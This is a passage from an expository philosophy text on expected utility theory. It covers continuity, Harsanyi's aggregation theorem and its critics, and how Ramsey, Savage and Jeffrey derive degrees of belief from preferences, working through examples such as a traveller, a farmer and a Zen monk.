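which is the formula for expected utility. The proof never assumes that she averages anything. It shows that her preferences are the same as if she did. The converse is also true: anyone who ranks lotteries by their expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

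### Ten dollars or death

Step 1 relies on the continuity axiom, which has an alarming consequence. Let L be gaining $10, M carrying on as before, and N dying. Continuity implies that the traveller finds some gamble between $10 and death exactly as good as carrying on as before, and that she would accept the gamble if the chance of death were any smaller. Many people say they would refuse such a gamble however small the chance of death.

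No utility for death is low enough to represent the preferences of someone who would really refuse to risk death for $10, however small the chance of dying. Suppose carrying on as before has a utility of 0 and getting the $10 has a utility of 1. If someone is indifferent between carrying on as before and a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of death and $10 otherwise, their utility for death is −999,999. If they are indifferent when the chance is one in a billion, it is −999,999,999. Someone who refuses at every chance above zero would need a utility lower than every number obtained this way, and no such number exists.

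Both Stefánsson and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, accepting a tiny chance of being killed by a car for a large chance of gaining $10. The example is good evidence that people do trade small risks of death for small rewards. It is a less convincing argument that they should, because someone could answer that she crosses without thinking about the risk and shouldn't.

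But it would be very hard to live by that answer. A person who gave survival absolute priority over money would pay any price for a route safer by one chance in a billion, and would consider the fare only when the risks were exactly equal. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem for moral rules that forbid killing an innocent person whatever is at stake, since many acts carry some small chance of doing so. Someone who accepts all this can still have orderly preferences, but a single utility can't represent them. We can instead give each option a list of numbers, comparing the first entries and using the second only to break ties.

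### Which comparisons the numbers support

The axioms fix the traveller's utilities except for the choice of unit and zero. If u represents her preferences in this way, so does u′ = au + b, for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Utility is therefore said to be unique up to a positive linear transformation. With a = 4 and b = 1, for instance, her utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 5, 4 and 1.

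On both scales, the difference in utility between the missed flight and the dull ride is three times the difference between the dull ride and the pleasant one. Such ratios of differences are the same on every permissible scale, so they reflect something about her preferences. But we cannot say that the pleasant ride is a third better than the dull one, because on the second scale it is only a quarter better. The missed flight's utility of 0 has no meaning either, since on the second scale its utility is 1.

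We also cannot use these utilities to compare how much different people would gain. Suppose the taxi has one seat left, and either the traveller or a colleague must take the train. The taxi has utility 1 for both of them, but the train has utility 0.75 for her and 0.5 for him. On these scales, getting the seat adds 0.25 for her and 0.5 for him. But we could equally well multiply all her utilities by ten, and then the seat would add 2.5 for her. Even if two people had the same preferences over every lottery, one might think the best outcome wonderful while the other thought it only less bad than the rest.

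### From satisfaction to a record of preferences

Bernoulli would have found it strange to construct utility from preferences. He took utility to be the satisfaction that money brings. In his view, it came before choice and explained why a merchant like Caius should insure his cargo.

On the modern view, utilities are derived from preferences and do not explain them. The traveller prefers the train to a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, and we assign the train a utility of 0.75 because of preferences like that one. Similarly, if we worked out Caius's utilities from the insurance he was willing to buy, they could not also explain why he bought it. Stefánsson therefore writes that an agent can be "represented as" maximising expected utility, which doesn't imply that she would recognise utility as anything in herself.

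One can accept the construction and still think that utility is real. Buchak separates the question of whether preferences define utility or only reveal it from whether utility corresponds to anything in the mind. A functionalist can hold that utility is partly defined by its role in preference and is also psychologically real. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, treats utility as a measure of how strongly an agent prefers some prospects to others, and points out that the axioms matter less if this strength is a real fact about her. It might then be measurable even when her preferences are incomplete and the theorem does not apply. If utility only redescribes her ranking, she has a utility scale only if she satisfies all the axioms.

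Suppose two travellers both feel that the dull ride is halfway in desirability between the pleasant ride and the missed flight. One is relaxed about risk and is indifferent between the dull ride and a lottery with a 0.5 chance of the pleasant ride and a 0.5 chance of the missed flight. The other hates leaving a flight to chance and is indifferent only when the chance of the pleasant ride is 0.75. The method gives them different utilities for the dull ride, although by their own account they want it equally. A realist about strength of desire can say that the second traveller's number reflects caution as well as desire. Someone who thinks utility is only a record of preferences can reply that "halfway" has no clear meaning until we define it by preferences between lotteries.

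### Harsanyi and his critics

This disagreement matters most in ethics, where people want to add utilities together. Utilitarians think the best state of affairs is the one with the greatest total well-being, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians said very little about why well-being should be added up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a proof. He assumed that the axioms hold both for each person's ranking of lotteries and for the overall ranking from society's point of view. He also assumed that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

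Sen objected that these are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which nobody had shown to measure welfare. Suppose, for example, that there are two people, Ann and Ben, and that each person's true welfare is the square of the utility we construct from their preferences. Squaring keeps each person's outcomes in the same order.

| | Utilities (Ann, Ben) | Sum of utilities | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
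| Equal policy | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Unequal policy | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher under the equal policy, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare would choose the unequal one. If welfare is the square of utility, Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots of people's welfare. This gives extra weight to people who are badly off, so it is not utilitarianism.

Weymark argued in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) that the axioms are only about how people rank lotteries, and that describing the ranking with numbers that we average is a convention. We could describe the same ranking with the squares of the expected utilities, and then Harsanyi's formula would no longer be a simple sum. According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, expected utility theory is ordinal, but Harsanyi's conclusion needs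 cardinal utility, meaning numbers whose differences measure something.

Harsanyi seems never to have seen the problem. He thought Sen was proposing to use people's utilities in every social decision while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he was right not to be troubled. She compares the case to movers who wonder whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. They cannot answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to width, surface area or volume. Similarly, she argues, the meaning of "well-being" before decision theory did not settle how much better one life was than another, so Harsanyi could legitimately use lotteries to settle it. This seems right if ordinary talk of well-being is that loose, but it would not persuade someone like the cautious traveller above, who thinks she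 can tell how much she wants the train without considering gambles.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant Sen a separate measure of welfare and try to show that it must agree with Harsanyi's. They start with a classical utilitarian who adds up welfare when no risk is involved, and assume that each person's welfare numbers match her own ranking of sure outcomes. They then suppose that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of constructed utilities must then rank sure outcomes the same way as the sum of welfare. If people's fortunes can vary independently enough, the two sums can agree everywhere only when each person's welfare is a positive linear transformation of her constructed utility, so one cannot be the square of the other. The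 result falls short of full utilitarianism because it still allows some people's welfare to count for more than others'.

If welfare is measured by the squares of Ann's and Ben's utilities, maximising it can conflict with preferences they share. A coin toss that gives one of them a utility of 1 and the other 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 for each, so both prefer the equal policy, which gives each 0.6 for certain. But total welfare is 1 however the coin lands, compared with 0.72 under the equal policy. A planner who maximised expected total welfare would therefore impose a gamble that neither of them wants. By Fleurbaey and Mongin's result, a planner who kept the squares could avoid overriding such unanimous preferences only by violating the axioms for lotteries. That is a serious problem for anyone who accepts those axioms for society as a whole, but some of Harsanyi's critics, including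 Sen, had already questioned them at that level.

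## How preferences yield degrees of belief

The lotteries used to measure the traveller's utilities had stated chances, but a traffic jam doesn't, so her choice between the taxi and the train depends on how likely she thinks a jam is as well as how much she values each outcome. Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey each showed how to recover both degrees of belief and utilities from a large enough set of preferences. Each had to make an assumption to separate the effects of belief and desire on preference, and most critics target those assumptions.

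### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey started from the rough psychological theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew that psychologists had discarded it, but thought it came close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is false. He only sketched the method he built on this theory, but Elliott (2017) reconstructs the steps in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*.

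Begin with a proposition that the traveller does not care about in itself and believes to degree one half. Suppose a stranger in another city is tossing a coin. We offer her the pleasant ride if it lands heads and the missed flight if it lands tails, or else the same gamble with the prizes swapped. Write b and w for the utilities of the better and the worse outcome, which we do not know yet, and q for her degree of belief in heads. If she is indifferent between the gambles, then

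bq + w(1 − q) = wq + b(1 − q),

which simplifies to (b − w)(2q − 1) = 0. She prefers the pleasant ride, so b − w is not zero, and q must be ½.

We can use this coin to find outcomes whose values lie halfway between those of two others. We assign the pleasant ride a value of 100 and the missed flight 0. If sitting in a jam and catching a later flight is as good to her as a toss between the pleasant ride and the missed flight, the later flight is worth 50. If the train is as good as a toss between the later flight and the pleasant ride, it is worth 75. Her brother has also offered her a lift on a route that never jams, but he talks all the way. If the lift is as good as a toss between the train and the pleasant ride, it is worth 87.5.

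Now we can measure her belief about the traffic. Suppose that A for certain is exactly as good to her as a gamble that yields B if p is true and C otherwise. If x is her degree of belief in p, then u(A) = x·u(B) + (1 − x)·u(C), and so

x = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If the airline would rebook her for free, taking the taxi would get her the pleasant ride if the road is clear and the later flight if it is jammed. If she finds this exactly as good as the lift from her brother, her degree of belief in a clear road is (87.5 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.75, and in a jam 0.25. Changing the unit or the zero of her utilities would not change these values, because the formula is a ratio of differences.

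Her concern about the traffic does not distort the measurement, because the outcomes B and C already include the state of the road and their utilities reflect it. The coin has to meet a stricter standard. Because the test swaps the prizes, each prize must be worth the same whichever way the coin falls. Elliott's example of a proposition that fails this standard is "puppies spread disease but kittens do not". Someone offered a puppy if this is true and a kitten if it is false would get the puppy only if puppies spread disease, which makes a puppy less desirable. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if its truth or falsity makes no such difference to the agent, and the first of his eight axioms is that the agent believes at least one ethically neutral proposition to degree one half.

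Critics doubt that any propositions are neutral. Ramsey defined neutrality using logical atomism, the doctrine that all facts are built from elementary ones, any of which could change while the rest stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept this doctrine. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even on Ramsey's definition hardly any proposition is neutral. Even whether Dan Quayle, the former American vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head matters in a world where one has bet on it. Elliott thinks this objection fails, because Ramsey compares worlds that are alike in every other respect, including what any bets pay. The reliance on atomism is harder to defend, and Elliott proves new theorems in Ramsey's style that need no neutral propositions. These theorems are possible partly because, as we saw in the taxi gamble, when the prizes already include the truth or falsity of the condition,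 the expected utility formula holds whether or not the agent cares about the condition.

Ramsey's method is also difficult to carry out in practice. Its outcomes are nearly complete histories of the world, and to offer them he imagined persuading the subject that we had "the power of the Almighty". Jeffrey objected that anyone who believed this would have changed her mind about many things before the measurement began. Ramsey himself had complained that proposing an ordinary bet might change someone's opinion. Richard Bradley suggests asking the subject to choose as if the options were available, without persuading her that they are. That seems the best solution, but it means giving up on inferring beliefs from actual choices.

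### Savage's prizes

Savage wanted to infer people's beliefs from their decisions. He distrusted simply asking them which of two events they thought more probable, because an answer unconnected to anything else they did would be of no use to a theory of decision, and he could test for any connection by observing their behaviour.

Savage's example is a man who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We ask him to pick one and offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones, whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, Savage says that the man thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. The promise removes the man's own stake in the eggs. Without it, he might prefer to get the dollar when his breakfast was spoiled.

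An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which there is a jam. Under the general definition, a person who prefers outcome X to outcome Y considers event E at least as likely as event F if and only if she ranks "X if E, Y otherwise" at least as high as "X if F, Y otherwise". Savage assumes that she has preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including many acts she could never perform.

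For this definition to yield probabilities, her preferences must satisfy six axioms:

- P1, ordering: her preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes outside event E, exchanging those shared outcomes for any other shared outcomes leaves the ranking of the two acts unchanged.
- P3, state neutrality: learning that some event has happened would not change her ranking of outcomes, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible.
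- P4: if she would rather stake one prize on E than on F, she would rather stake any other prize on E than on F.
- P5: there are at least two outcomes between which she is not indifferent.
- P6: if she prefers f to g, then for any outcome X, however good or bad, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting X in place of what f or g yields in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

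Savage illustrates the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. P2 gives a precise meaning to "would buy if he knew". To compare two acts given a Republican win, we change them so that they have the same outcome in every state of the world where the Republican loses, and see which one he prefers. P2 guarantees that his preference does not depend on which shared outcomes we choose.

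P3 can seem false if one mistakes acts for outcomes. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replies that buying either one is an act. The outcomes are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with no shade, fiddling with a new racket while the others swim. Learning where the picnic will be does not change how she ranks those outcomes.

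P4 rules out picking the brown egg when the prize is a dollar and the white one when the prize is a penny. Savage admits that someone might really do this, because a penny is not worth much thought, and he proposes to pretend that thinking takes no effort. P5 excludes only a person who does not care what happens to her, and we could learn nothing about her beliefs from her choices.

Given these five axioms, "at least as likely as" behaves the way a comparison of probabilities should. Savage left the proof to his readers, and Mayo-Wilson (2014) writes it out in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*. Any two events are comparable because P5 guarantees that there is a prize worth having, P1 ensures that the agent can rank a bet that pays it on one event against a bet that pays it on the other, and P4 ensures that the ranking is the same for all other prizes. P3 ensures that no event is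 less likely than an impossible one. P2 implies that adding a third event that overlaps with neither side of a comparison leaves the comparison unchanged. Savage explains this last property as adding a consolation prize to both bets. If the agent would rather bet on a jam than on a rail strike, she should still prefer the bet on the jam when both bets also pay out if there is fog but neither a jam nor a strike.

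This gives only an order of likelihood. To get numbers, Savage needs P6, which implies that the states can be divided into events as improbable as we like. This is easier to accept if we imagine a coin being tossed repeatedly. Suppose the traveller thinks the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally likely. If she would rather stake a prize on a jam than on any 204 sequences, but would rather stake it on any 205 than on a jam, her probability for a jam lies between 0.1992 and 0.2002. More tosses would narrow the range further. Like the continuity axiom, P6 also implies that no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse to risk it however small its probability.

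Savage's theorem is that if her preferences satisfy P1 to P6, there is exactly one probability function P on events, and a utility function u on outcomes that is unique except for its unit and zero, such that she ranks acts by

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)u(f(sₙ)),

where f(s₁) is what act f yields in state s₁, and so on. For acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, he adds a seventh axiom in the spirit of the second. Ramsey found utilities first and used them to measure belief. Savage works the other way round: once he has the probabilities, every act becomes a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities.

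### Lemonade in the wrong weather

Not all of Savage's axioms are plausible as demands of reason. In *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* (2014), Richard Bradley follows Patrick Suppes in separating requirements of rationality from structural axioms, which are needed only for the proof. P5 and P6 are structural. James Joyce also counts completeness as structural, along with the assumption that the agent ranks every function from states to outcomes. John Broome calls this last assumption the rectangular field assumption, and it causes many problems.

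Suppose you are buying drinks for the weekend and like lemonade better on a hot day than on a cold one. "I drink lemonade" cannot be an outcome, because its value depends on the weather, and P3 would fail. The outcome has to be more specific, such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But if that is an outcome and cold weather is a state, then one of the acts you must rank yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension within the theory. The more detail we put into the outcomes to make P3 plausible, the more acts stop making sense. Savage cannot discard these acts, because he defines preferences between outcomes through constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state.

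The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage answered that such acts need not be available to anyone, and compared them to construction lines in geometry. Bradley thinks Savage underestimated the difficulty, and gives the example of life insurance. Being paid while alive and being paid while dead are not equally good, so the outcome has to be "the policy pays and I am dead". One of Savage's acts then has this outcome in a state where I am alive. Somebody could draw a construction line, but it is hard to see what preferring this act would involve.

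In the same exchange, Savage suggested that an outcome is ultimately an experience, so its value need not depend on the state of the world. Bradley replies that even the value of an experience depends on the state of the world. He would generally rather be amused than sad, but not when a close friend has just died.

The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the acts do not affect how likely the states are, which is why the traveller could not use catching and missing the flight as her states. A smoker cannot use "I live past 80" and "I do not" either, and needs states such as the different ways her body might react to smoking. But to know which states are suitable, we must know which ones she believes to be independent of her acts, and the theorem is supposed to derive her beliefs from her preferences. An observer who knows only her preferences therefore cannot tell whether he may apply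 the theorem. This circularity does not undermine the theorem as mathematics, or as advice to someone who knows what she believes. Bradley finds it remarkable that writers on the measurement of belief have almost ignored the problem.

### The farmer's even bets

Even when all six axioms hold, the probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if we assume that utility does not vary with the state. Consider a farmer who is exactly as willing to stake a prize on a wet summer as on a dry one, whatever the prize. By Savage's definition, she thinks the two equally likely. But she would make the same bets if she thought a wet summer four times as likely and any gain mattered four times as much to her in a dry summer, when her crops fail.

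| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| First account: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First account: utilities multiplied by | 1 | 1 |
| Second account: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second account: utilities multiplied by | 0.625 | 2.5 |

Take an act whose outcomes have utilities of 60 in a wet summer and 20 in a dry one. On the first account, it is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. On the second, the utilities become 37.5 and 50, and the act is worth 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 40. Every other act also has the same value on both accounts, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Only the product of probability and multiplier affects her preferences, so any probabilities above zero will fit her choices if we choose the multipliers to match.

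P3 does not rule out the second account, because it requires only that the farmer rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by 2.5 keeps them in order. P4 does not rule it out either, because the multiplier is the same for large and small prizes. Savage's theorem yields 0.5 because his formula uses a single utility function for all states, but the farmer's preferences do not force us to use that formula. An insurer who took her even bets as evidence that she had no idea about the weather could be badly wrong.

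Describing the outcomes more fully is not enough either. If "£100 when the crops have failed" and "£100 after a good harvest" are separate outcomes, they can have different utilities, but Savage's theory then requires an impossible act, one that yields "£100 when the crops have failed" in a year when the harvest is good.

Economists and philosophers disagree about how much preferences can still reveal about beliefs when utility depends on the state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, reports that in most of the literature, the problem is considered soluble only when the agent can influence which state comes about. If the farmer could pay to make rain more likely, the amount she was willing to pay would show how much she wanted it, which her bets do not. Baccelli argues that a solution is possible even when the agent has no such influence. But in an earlier paper,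 *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. For instance, we might ask the farmer whether she would rather have a dry summer and £100 or a wet summer and £100. She may well have a preference, but nobody can offer her that choice. Anyone who holds that a preference is only a pattern of choice must therefore accept that choices between bets do not determine what she believes. The next section discusses whether her actual degree of belief is 0.5 or 0.8.

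### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey avoided these problems by treating states, acts and outcomes all as propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds, so beliefs and desires have the same objects. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Since "£100 when the crops have failed" is a single proposition with its own desirability, we don't have to assume that money has the same value in every state. The agent also ranks only propositions that she thinks possible, so when she knows the day is cold, she doesn't have to rank drinking lemonade in hot weather.

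To find the desirability of a proposition p, divide it into mutually exclusive ways p₁, …, pₙ in which it could be true, and weight each by its probability given p:

Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p).

The table that misled the traveller, with "I catch the flight" and "I miss it" as its columns, is now harmless. If she takes the taxi, the probability that she catches the flight is 0.8, and if she takes the train it is 1. The desirability of taking the taxi is therefore 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and that of taking the train is 75. The formula uses probabilities that depend on the act, so she can divide up the possibilities however she finds natural. (Whether the probability of a result given an act is the right thing to use, when the act may be only a sign of the result, is a dispute for a later section.)

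In this theory, acts have probabilities. Suppose the traveller gives a probability of 0.6 to taking the taxi and 0.4 to taking the train. Then "I take the taxi or the train" has a desirability of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 75 = 78. She views her own choice as if from outside, which is a possible weakness, according to the encyclopedia, if a theory of decision should show things from the agent's own point of view.

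The 78 falls between 75 and 80, which illustrates averaging, the most distinctive of Jeffrey's conditions on preference. Averaging requires that if p and q cannot both be true, then p ≽ q if and only if p ≽ (p or q) ≽ q. A proposition therefore cannot be better than all the ways it might be true, or worse than all of them. Averaging serves some of the same purposes as the sure-thing principle but is less demanding, and it holds even when acts affect the probabilities of states.

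Impartiality, the other new condition, brings beliefs into the theory. Suppose you receive a parcel that might hold socks, a calendar or a book. You want the book and would like the other two equally little. Someone tells you either "it is the socks or the book" or "it is the calendar or the book". If the socks and the calendar are equally likely, the two messages are equally good news. If the socks are less likely than the calendar, the first message is better because it leaves a higher chance of the book. For example, suppose the book has a desirability of 10 and the others have a desirability of 0, and the probabilities are 0.2 for the book, 0.2 for the socks and 0.3 for the calendar. The first message is then worth 10 × 0.2/0.4 = 5 and the second 10 × 0.2/0.5 = 4.

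Indifference between two such messages is thus a test of equal probability. The test should give the same answer whichever third possibility we use, and the Impartiality axiom requires this. Let p and q be incompatible and equally good. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r" for some r that is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are, then the same holds for every such r. The condition resembles Savage's P4, with r in the role of the prize. Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it", and he justified it by the plausibility of the result. The parcel example gives a further reason to accept it, although the argument assumes that the agent already weighs desirabilities by probabilities.

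The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that Jeffrey's theory needed in work published in 1966 and 1967. Bolker assumes a set of propositions that includes the negation of each member and the combinations of any members. He also assumes that every possible proposition in the set divides into finer ones, for example by adding how a coin lands. If a person's preferences over all the possible propositions are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy averaging and impartiality, then some probability function and desirability function obey Jeffrey's formula, and the person prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher desirability.

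### Sunshine, rain and the missing belief

Bolker's theorem guarantees that such a pair of functions exists, but usually there are many. In the table below, two accounts of the same person's attitudes to tomorrow's weather disagree about almost everything:

| | First desirability | First probability | Second desirability | Second probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 4 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
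| Cloud | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rain | −3 | 0.4 | −6 | 0.2 |

She thinks rain is more likely than sunshine on the first account and less likely on the second, but her preferences are the same on both. "Sunshine or cloud" is worth 2 on the first account and 1.5 on the second, and ranks between sunshine and cloud on both. "Cloud or rain" is worth about −1.7 on the first and about −2.4 on the second, and ranks between cloud and rain on both. "Sunshine or rain" is worth exactly 0 on both, the same as cloud.

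The second account comes from multiplying each proposition's probability in the first by 1 + D/6, where D is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same number. Sunshine's probability of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 10/6 = 0.5, and its desirability of 4 becomes 4 ÷ (10/6) = 2.4. The product of probability and desirability does not change, so good prospects become likelier but less good, and bad ones become less likely but worse. A higher D still gives a higher new desirability, so no preference changes. The rule works as long as 1 + D/6 is positive for every proposition she ranks. If desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit, no rule of this kind would work, and the probabilities would be unique.

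In one way, this is worse than the farmer's case, where we could get a single answer by assuming that utility does not vary with the state. Jeffrey's theory does not let us do that. Economists have largely ignored the theory, perhaps because many of them are suspicious of talk of beliefs that preferences cannot reveal. Here, even perfectly rational preferences do not reveal which of two events a person thinks more likely.

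Joyce draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to settle what a person believes, and that Savage obtained a unique answer only by imposing conditions that were too strong. To get a unique answer, we can add axioms about belief itself. We then start with two rankings of propositions, one by how much the person prefers them and one by how likely she thinks they are, and require each to be orderly and the two to be consistent with each other. With suitable axioms for the likelihood ranking, which the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas supplied in 1964, the rankings determine one probability function and fix the desirabilities except for their unit and zero. In the weather example, her opinion that rain is more likely than sunshine would rule out the second account. This seems a sensible solution for anyone who thinks that beliefs exist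 independently of preferences, but it abandons the project of deriving beliefs from preferences alone.

Bradley keeps closer to that project. In 1998 he showed that one can get a unique probability by adding conditional propositions to the things a person ranks, together with some axioms about preferences for them. To see how this helps, give the person in the table two plans. On the first, she has a picnic if it is sunny. On the second, she visits a museum if it rains. Otherwise she takes the day as it comes. Suppose that, on the first account, a sunny day with a picnic has a desirability of 6 and a rainy day at the museum −1.5. By the rule above, these become 3 and −2 on the second account. If a plan is worth the average of what it yields in each kind of weather, weighted by the probability of that weather, the values are:

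| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic if sunny | 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × (−6) = 0.3 |
| Museum if rainy | 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1.5) = 0.6 | 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.8 |

The accounts now disagree about her preferences. If she is indifferent between the plans, the second account is wrong.

These plans look much like Savage's acts, since each assigns something to every kind of weather. In Bradley's later work, Savage's theory becomes a special case of a broader theory centred on Jeffrey's. The extra precision comes from assumptions about what "if" means and how much one should want a conditional to be true, and philosophers disagree more about conditionals than about probability.

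## What representation theorems show about an agent's mind

Suppose the traveller's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. By his theorem, we can describe her as maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.2 for a traffic jam. Many philosophers go further and conclude that she really is confident of a jam to degree 0.2, and that everyone's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, sets out the usual argument roughly like this:

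1. An ideally rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, using just one probability function and one utility scale.
3. If we can represent her in this way, the representation is accurate, so the two functions describe what she actually believes and wants.
4. An ideally rational person's degrees of belief therefore obey the laws of probability.

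It would also follow that she maximises expected utility, given what she believes and wants. Later sections deal with the axioms, and step 2 is mathematics, so the dispute about minds is mostly about step 3. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also imagine Jones, who pours a fine whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If all his choices look like those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, his preferences satisfy the axioms, and without step 3 we have no grounds for criticising him.

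Bradley complains that decision theorists have rarely separated measuring a person's beliefs from justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like. Ramsey's method could measure people's beliefs if they actually maximise expected utility, but that would not give anyone a reason to do so.

### Belief as whatever makes sense of behaviour

One defence of step 3 is interpretationism, the view that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than behaving in ways that those beliefs and desires make sense of. This view underlies what Davidson called "radical interpretation", the inference from choices to beliefs and desires. As Buchak explains, Lewis thought the rule guiding this inference, that rational agents maximise expected utility, was close to true by definition. According to interpretationism, if the best overall account of the traveller's behaviour gives her a degree of belief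 of 0.2 in a jam, that is her degree of belief, because there is no further fact about what she believes.

Elliott treats interpretationism as one form of preference functionalism, his term for any view that characterises degrees of belief largely in terms of preferences. A preference functionalist can still hold that beliefs are real inner states. For example, a state might count as confidence that the road is clear because of the preferences it typically produces.

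We can test these views on the farmer from the previous section, who bets evenly on a wet or a dry summer. If only her bets matter, there is no fact about whether she believes in a wet summer to degree 0.5, or to degree 0.8 while caring more about gains in a dry one. But Lewis's interpreter also tries to credit people with the beliefs that their evidence supports. If the farmer has spent the week reading forecasts of rain, 0.8 is the better interpretation. That seems right, but the interpreter relies on what she has read and could not have reached this conclusion from a theorem about her preferences.

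On the opposing view, beliefs and desires are states in their own right that help cause preferences. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow on the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before. An interpretationist can answer that the story is impossible, because desires that Holmes is never inclined to act on could not be his. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this answer relies on an extra assumption about how belief and preference are connected, and that step 3 needed an argument for that assumption.

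Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave a less fantastic example in 2007. A Zen monk gazes across a valley and believes that Mount Everest is on the other side. He is indifferent among all things, so he is as willing to bet against this as on it. He is more confident of some things than others, but his preferences don't reflect this. If we give every outcome the same utility, any probability function fits his preferences. Savage's axiom P5 excludes such a person, but Eriksson and Hájek argue that he still has beliefs.

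A functionalist can reply that the monk's state counts as belief because of what it does in most people, or what it would do in him if he started to care about something. This is a good reply, but it means we can't always find a person's beliefs in their own preferences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief should be a primitive concept, which the theory uses without defining.

### Definition or discovery

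Meacham and Weisberg's general argument against using the theorems this way is that a claim linking the theorems' functions to people's actual beliefs and desires is either an unjustified hypothesis about people or an uninteresting definition.

The boldest hypothesis is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting functions describe their minds. The preference reversals described earlier count against it, and so do more ordinary choices. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by saying that they enjoy a bargain on groceries more. But if we adjust utility to fit every habit and impulse, it becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

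Meacham and Weisberg also object to the weaker hypothesis that the functions describe people approximately, because rivals such as prospect theory approximate people better. We already knew what expected utility theory gets roughly right, such as that people tend to stake more on what they are more confident of. A still weaker hypothesis, close to step 3, is that the functions would describe us if our preferences satisfied the axioms. No experiment contradicts or supports this, because nobody has met a person whose preferences do. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would be free of bodily desires. We might be, or we might instead have developed iron wills or befriended every sentient being.

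One could instead define "degree of belief" and "utility" as the numbers that the theorem yields. Anyone who has degrees of belief in this sense automatically maximises expected utility, and anyone whose preferences violate the axioms has no such degrees of belief. The advice to maximise expected utility would then apply only to people who already do so.

The argument is convincing against the definition. It is less decisive against a looser interpretationism, on which an interpreter looks for the best account of a person's behaviour as a whole and can attribute some of her choices to carelessness. But the interpreter still has to explain why he should use expected utility theory to interpret people when other theories predict their choices better. He might say that understanding someone means finding her reasonable, not just predictable. He would then need an argument that maximising expected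 utility is reasonable, and that argument could not depend on his account of belief.

### The beliefs that Savage's theorem leaves out

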